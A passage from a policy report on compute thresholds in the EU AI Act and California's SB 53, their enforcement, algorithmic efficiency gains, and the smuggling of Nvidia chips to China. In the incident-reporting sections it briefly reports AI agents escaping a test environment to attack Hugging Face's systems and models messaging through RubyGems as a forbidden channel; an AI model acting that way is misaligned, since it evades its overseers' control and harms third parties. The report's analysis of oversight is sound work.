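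But the Commission also counts synthetic data that the developer generated and threw away. If the developer kept only the best tenth of what the parent model generated, generation took 10^25 FLOP and the small model is just over the threshold. If the same data were publicly accessible, the total for the same weights would fall by a factor of more than 80, to 1.2 × 10^23. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet, but the exclusion gives a developer near the threshold a reason to publish its synthetic data.

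SB 53 has a single sentence on which compute counts toward its threshold. It includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law has no rule on synthetic data, discarded runs or auxiliary models, so two honest Californian developers could count the same work differently.

### A company that builds on an open model

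In a hypothetical case, company A trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. The model's training compute is 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B downloads the model, trains it further and offers the result in Europe and California.

Company A used nine times the EU's systemic-risk threshold for training compute, so it has the full set of duties there despite the open licence. It has no duties in California, because it used less than the state's threshold of 10^26 operations.

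The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For B, that threshold is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10 trillion further tokens. The Commission reasons that A can't foresee the risks created by a change of that size.

| B's further training | B's own compute | Model's total | B in the EU | B in California |
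|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Not a provider | Not a frontier developer |
| 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.35 × 10^26 | Provider, systemic risk | Not a frontier developer |
| 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Provider, systemic risk | Frontier developer |

In the second and third cases, B must notify the Commission and manage the modified model's risks. B's documentation need cover only the modification, and A keeps its duties for the original model.

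The Californian results depend on two mismatched definitions in SB 53. The law includes the original run in a modified model's total compute, so B's model is a "frontier model" in all three cases. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The natural reading excludes compute that A paid for, so in the first two cases California has a frontier model for which nobody owes a report. A prosecutor could argue that the original run also counts towards B's use, which would make B a frontier developer from the start. The definitions do not settle which reading is correct.

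The EU rule also changes if A has kept its training compute secret and B cannot estimate it. The Commission then replaces A's figure with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so B becomes a provider at a third of that, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. B would reach this by training on only about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it would be a provider even in the first case.

The Commission expects few companies to reach the one-third threshold for now. Most fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, uses far less compute, so the threshold is a poor indicator of how dangerous a modification is.

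### How a regulator finds out

In the EU, the Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, because any later fine-tuning it does counts toward the same model and may push the total over the threshold.

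All of this depends on developers reporting honestly. The developer also judges whether its estimate is within the Commission's 30% margin, so it could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25. That error matters little for a model close to the threshold. A bigger problem is that the notification system cannot detect a run that a developer hides altogether.

California requires even less disclosure. A frontier developer's published report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, but it need not give training compute. A company that decides it is below 10^26 files nothing, so the state has no figure to question. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can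 verify who falls under them.

The European Commission can next request documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand whatever it needs to check a provider's compliance. Its *General FAQ* says the technical documentation includes computational resources and energy consumption. The provider writes these documents too, but it can be harder to invent a consistent set of records than a single number, and the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers. Cloud companies already keep their own logs of chip-hours and chip types for billing, Ansari notes, but these logs do not cover privately owned data centres or add up work spread over several clouds.

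Employees who worked on an undeclared training run could also expose it, without any measurement of the chips. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, and the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has opened a reporting channel for them.

Finally, the AI Office can examine the model itself. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists evaluations among the Office's powers, along with corrective orders and fines. The German trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it. Testing can show what a model can do, but not how many FLOP were used to train it. That may be enough for the EU, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities.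 California's definition has no capability-based alternative, so testing could not settle whether its law applies.

### How many models are over the thresholds

Outsiders have to estimate the number of models above each threshold, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. In June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP, and it projected about ten above 10^26 by 2026. The number above 10^25 must have risen considerably since then, given the growth in training compute.

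Even the 2025 count was above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a training threshold should cover. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. The AI Act also requires it to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. If complete, the list would let outsiders compare companies' notifications with Epoch's estimates. A large model's absence from the list would be a reason to send questions, although Epoch can only count announced models.

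### What the American order and California's law produced

Executive Order 14110 produced some reports in the fifteen months it was in force. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Commerce Department, and BIS later described a pilot survey of companies. When it proposed the permanent rule, BIS expected no more than about 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The Act keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were or whether officials used them.

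The order showed that the government could get answers from a few large American companies that were willing to cooperate. Ansari concludes from the order that compute reporting is administratively workable. The evidence for this is weaker than a permanent rule would have given, because BIS never had to enforce quarterly reports or pursue a company that left something out.

California's law has a similar problem with secrecy. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the state's approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. The frameworks and model reports are public, apart from permitted redactions. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027.

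That summary may be short, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke the deception.

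In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was reported hurt, so the incident could qualify only through the clause on deception. That would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and on how one describes the test's purpose.

### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

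The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests that week.

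Mondaq describes two sets of questions. The first covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission did not name them. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so the 10^25 threshold helped determine which questions a company had to answer.

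The second set is the best public evidence so far on compliance. More than 30 companies had not published a summary a year after the duty began. Some of them may not be late, because companies have until 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025. Still, many companies appear not to have complied until an official wrote to them, and a missing notification about training compute is harder to spot than a missing summary.

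The requests were titled "Simple request for information". The Act treats AI systems separately from models. For AI systems, Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a false reply. For general-purpose models, the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

Incident reporting has been harder to assess. Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking by their models before the news became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI also filed a serious incident report that it may not have been required to file, according to an article on a training company's website (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

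OpenAI did not formally report another incident, in which its models used the software platform RubyGems to communicate. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed in September that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A model that sends messages through a forbidden channel does not obviously cause any of these.

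Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

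The exemption also affects the compute threshold. A provider must notify the Commission before training ends if it plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP, but this duty applies only to companies that put models on the EU market. The Commission treats internal use as equivalent to a release when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that used a very large model only for its own research could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission. California's law is broader because it applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model, and it requires large developers to provide information about internal use.

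Hardwareluxx reports that by October the Commission had judged the voluntary accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded more. Constantin (2026) calls this an investigation in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The demands cover the same subjects as the August safety requests, so they may be the same letters. The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

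## Getting the same capability from less training compute

California, New York and the EU set their thresholds as fixed numbers of FLOP, but developers keep getting more capability from each FLOP of training. They find better algorithms and data, spend more computation when the finished model runs, and build on models someone else has trained. A model can therefore reach a capability that used to require a training run above the threshold, even though its own counted training compute is below it.

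### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed fell by a factor of three each year. Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives that factor a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64.

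Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The full range for this factor is 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a factor of 20, and the two older families imply 4 and 5.

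*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, by tracking the smallest training run that had reached each level so far. It was written by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and the researcher's own weighting gives about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the 60-fold figure deserves little confidence. His own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

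Catching up is faster partly because a follower can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained this way, but a regulator who wants to know when a capability will be available below a compute threshold should include them. The faster rate is possible only after someone has built the larger model.

The time it takes for a requirement to fall tenfold, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, is 1 ÷ log10(yearly reduction).

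| Yearly reduction | Source of the estimate | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 1 year |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted | 7 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

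These rates may not hold for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale over that period, against the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper implies. They argue that most of the difference comes from inventions that help more as training runs grow. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of its predecessor's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If they are right, a limit on compute also slows the progress that would make the limit less effective. However, they extrapolated from tiny training runs to runs many thousands of times larger.

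Better data, which chip controls do not restrict, may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared a 2019 model design and dataset with modern ones in small experiments and found that most of the gain came from the data.

### More computation at inference

A trained model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it break a problem into steps and correct mistakes. Generating ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much computation.

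An operator can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed (1 − 0.95^50). This works well for a computer program that the operator can test, but badly for a question whose right answer nobody can recognise. It does not work at all if the model never succeeds.

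*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured how inference trades against training on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Using a tenth of the training compute therefore required about 14 times as many tokens. The paper gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match those token counts. Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023.

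Inference FLOP probably increases by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. On that rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute uses about a third as much compute per token, so 14 times as many tokens require between four and five times the FLOP.

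Using more inference compute can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although for most tests that number has grown over time. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) similarly says that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

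How well inference compute replaces training compute also depends on the difficulty of the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. This suggests that inference replaces training less well on hard tasks, since the model with less training gained less from thinking longer, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training best on such tasks. In a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds that extra attempts beat extra training only if the task is easy enough and the method for choosing among the answers is good.

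Long reasoning is wasteful on some tasks. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that on general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the training compute to match a reasoning model with 3 billion. The reasoning models also wrote answers 10 to 15 times as long.

A rule that counts only training compute determines a model's legal status before anyone knows how much compute its users will use. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet it can match a model at the threshold on GPQA if the user pays for 14 times as many tokens. This would be ruinously expensive for a company serving millions of people, but a minor expense for someone with a few important questions. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons.

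*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that using more compute at inference could reduce the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, that would take about 200 times as many tokens, and many models would stop improving before reaching that number.

One remedy is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms. But inference compute varies with every user, while training compute is fixed at release, so a regulator would have to choose a standard inference budget.

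Developers also use inference during training, by letting one model reason at length and training the next on its outputs. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model this way, using outputs from o1. The EU's threshold covers some of this inference because it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

### Starting from a finished model

A developer that starts with an existing model avoids most of the compute needed to train one from scratch. In Epoch AI's list of estimates, individual techniques applied after pre-training usually improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Training a model to reason improved its results on mathematics and science tests as much as about ten times more training compute would have.

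Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and adds reasoning training that takes another 10^23. On those tests, the result might perform like an older kind of model trained with 5 × 10^25. The EU would count its training compute as 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold for systemic risk, and the company would have done far too little training to become a provider under the Commission's one-third rule.

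A separate limit on further training would cover this case. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only MIRI's specifies such a limit numerically. It would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP and complete training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A small cluster can do 10^23 FLOP of training in days, so an inspector would have trouble finding a violation. The limit would also apply to much ordinary commercial work, which is acceptable in a treaty meant to halt AI development but not in a law meant to pick out a few risky models.

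### A poor proxy or a first filter

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that these problems make compute the wrong thing to regulate. As Ansari summarises her case, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, risk does not always rise with compute, and thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. A small model with the right data and tools could be more dangerous than a large one.

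Defenders of thresholds accept much of this and make more modest claims for them. Ansari regards them as a useful pre-screen that can't regulate what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for a pragmatic compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. On this view, officials use a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and the government can revise it when it no longer identifies the right ones.

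The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* reports that it scored 65.9 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use, an average of ten tests. Llama 3.1 405B, released 14 months earlier, took ten times as much compute and scored below 30, yet it is the only one of the two that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk.

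Part of the gap comes from the tests, since newer developers may train with them in mind and long reasoning raises scores. But switching on reasoning raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 41 to 50, so reasoning probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 35 points.

The case supports Hooker on capability, though a high test score does not establish that a model is dangerous. It also exposes a weakness in defending the threshold as a first filter. Catching too many models does no harm, because a closer review can release them, as the EU does when a provider rebuts the presumption. But a model below the threshold gets no closer review unless an official seeks it out. The Commission can designate such a model for its capabilities, but it would then be relying on an assessment of capability rather than on the threshold.

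Lowering the EU threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek's model, though perhaps not its successors. Even a critic of MIRI's method predicted that by September 2026 some model would reach a score of 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 13 times less.

### Other triggers

Capability tests come much closer than training compute does to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, and they would have identified DeepSeek's model. The tests need a fixed budget of tokens and tools, because the same model can score very differently with more of either. They also need constant replacement, as Ho, Denain and colleagues note that models reach the top of most tests within years or even months. The larger drawback is that nobody can test a model before training it. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance, so a compute threshold remains the better trigger for a duty to notify the government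 before a training run.

A threshold on the developer's size or spending would cover work that a compute count for a single model leaves out. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest includes experiments that help later models need less compute to train. A spending threshold also still applies when one model becomes more efficient.

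OpenAI spends about ten times as much on compute as the two Chinese companies, which can learn from the leaders what works and skip many of the experiments. A threshold on company compute spending that is high enough to single out companies like OpenAI would miss a smaller company whose models are not far behind. Such a threshold is better suited to deciding which companies should have duties about security and internal use of AI than to finding dangerous models.

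The law could also lower the FLOP threshold on a schedule. The EU's AI Act allows updates but, according to Ansari's hardware survey, contains no automatic formula. A good formula would be hard to write because the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the threshold started at 10^25 FLOP and fell threefold each year, it would be 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, which might still be workable. If it fell 60-fold each year, it would be 2.8 × 10^21, which would cover companies with a few dozen chips. Regular reviews are safer, provided the regulator tests models just below the threshold to see what it is missing.

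Regulators cannot keep lowering the threshold forever. Barnett warns that governing through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this point could be further away than the trend among large models implies, because the biggest efficiency gains may be unavailable to anyone with so little compute.

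## Keeping track of chips after they are sold

Export limits and training thresholds are easier to enforce when officials know who has the chips. But no agency or company continuously records where a server is after it leaves the factory. Each firm in the supply chain knows its own supplier and customer, and BIS pieces the rest together from licence files, tips and occasional visits.

### From the factory to the data centre

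Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders a server with eight H100s. Nvidia knows which server builder bought the processors, and the builder knows the delivery address, which may be a distributor's. The news site MeriTalk reports that BIS began requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries only in November 2026. Before that, BIS might not have known about the sale, and the seller was responsible for checking that the buyer was genuine.

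The seller can ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer says who will use the server, where, and for what purpose. Park (2025), in *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, advises companies to consider asking for one, and to identify the end user even when the buyer is American. A false statement can help prosecutors later. But the buyer writes the statement, and it covers only the buyer's plans on the day of the sale.

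Customs officers see a server when it crosses a border, under the shipper's description. American officers see only goods that enter or leave the United States, so they don't see a server built in Taiwan and shipped to a Malaysian customer. The US government therefore depends on other governments to monitor these shipments. Fortune (2025) reported that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that Malaysia's trade minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules.

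Trade records suggest why the US was worried. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the data can't show that smuggling caused it. Legal shipments through a third country can also produce a gap, because importing countries often record where goods originated and exporting countries record the declared destination.

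Chips become harder to track if the cloud company resells the server. A resale to China would need a licence, but BIS does not require owners to report every transfer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China by "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

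Someone has to visit the data centre to be sure the server is still there. Nvidia inspects some large installations. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese company was big enough to require an Nvidia visit, though the visit was meant to check that the equipment was properly installed. BIS also makes visits, which it calls end-use checks.

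### What BIS has to work with

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that BIS had only 11 export control officers making these checks abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. These officers cover all exports with both civilian and military uses. One Singapore cloud company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, enough for 17,000 eight-chip servers.

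David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told the hearing that chip smuggling "is going on" and that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and officers abroad. BIS had about $191 million in funding, and in fiscal year 2025 it collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. The recent settlements Peters cited were with Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and Applied Materials, which makes manufacturing equipment, so they are not evidence that BIS catches smuggled AI chips.

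CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the enforcement part of the BIS budget at $55 million. It estimates that smugglers profited $140 million from three cases reported in the press. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the agency's total budget to $313 million. Peters also wanted larger penalties, starting at four times the value of the illegal transaction.

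### How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS simulated small purchases through resellers and large ones by cloud companies, using order sizes from press reports where it could. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, but it thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the total smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 and combined them. For the first, it listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing from the legal supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median result was 530,000.

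The estimated total depends most on the allowance for unnoticed smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect 25% of the trade, so a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies that about 130,000 of those alleged to have been smuggled arrived. The total would be about 165,000 if they detected 80%, and 1.3 million if they detected 10%. Epoch AI had no detection rate for chips and chose its figure partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

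The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers, so for 2024 Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added some chips for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

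Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on the first, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely.

The table compares the estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the earlier figures for 2025 from CNAS's work.

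| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

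Epoch AI's chip count for 2024 is about 25% higher than CNAS's. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at about 50%, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

The estimates agree partly because Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent studies. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, because two unproven cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged chips. In one of them, the Megaspeed case, Epoch AI's own model includes the possibility that no chips went to China.

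The Malaysian trade gap is a more independent check. Its $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in Epoch AI's largest case, and Malaysia is only one route. Shipment records show far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total, but it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. A total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it is nearer 200,000 or a million.

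### Two prosecutions

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into exports of H100s and H200s from the United States. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. The department says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025).

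The $160 million includes attempted exports. Epoch AI's list of cases includes 1,776 chips for Hao Global, the number believed to have reached China, according to the plea deal. Beyond those who pleaded guilty, prosecutors charged two other businessmen with conspiracy. They also accused the network of giving false descriptions and destinations on export papers. Park notes that President Trump announced his plan to allow H200 sales to China on the same day as the Justice Department's statement.

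The largest case of 2026 concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March, prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. Each man faces three conspiracy counts, according to CFO Dive. Police had arrested two of them, and the third was a fugitive, when the US Department of Justice published *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated.

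The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors say was passing them on. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from shipments in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most of the servers ended up there. Epoch AI's model therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Even $510 million is more than three times the total in Operation Gatekeeper, but it remains an allegation until a court rules or the defendants plead guilty.

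### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and, according to press accounts, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of purchases. The suspicion that some of its chips went to China rests largely on a gap in inventory. Megaspeed had reportedly imported 136,000 or more chips, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, but their absence from the inventory is not proof of where they are. C4ADS adds that the company's ownership is opaque and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

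The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel had made that decision after some of the company's inspections were blocked. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

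BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had cut the company off. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). By then the case was front-page news because Huang had briefly lost his job over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

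BIS also listed six other companies in Southeast Asia, including a unit of Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Listing the companies for this risk did not require BIS to show that any of them had smuggled anything. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips. Ten days after the listing, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the same hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

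Lawyers and former officials also argued about the listing's scope. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, pointed out that it lacked a footnote that BIS normally uses to cover foreign-made goods, which include most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports. BIS is probably right about the most powerful chips, because one of the foreign direct product rules already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The missing footnote could still matter for less powerful chips.

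### A registry of chips

A registry would record each controlled chip's serial number and current owner. CNAS proposed something similar in June 2025, recommending that BIS require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership. It believes BIS could do this under its existing powers.

BIS would need staff to process the notices and inspectors to compare them with the machines in a data centre. It would also need foreign resellers to file honestly. Someone who has illegally sold a server will not report the sale. But the registry would still list the last lawful owner, and BIS could ask that company to show it the server. Investigators in the Megaspeed case had to reconstruct this information from Nvidia's sales records and a separate inventory.

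### Checking location by signal delay

Chips could also report their own location. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who worked on CNAS's smuggling estimate, describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers. A landmark at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to answer with a cryptographic proof of its identity.

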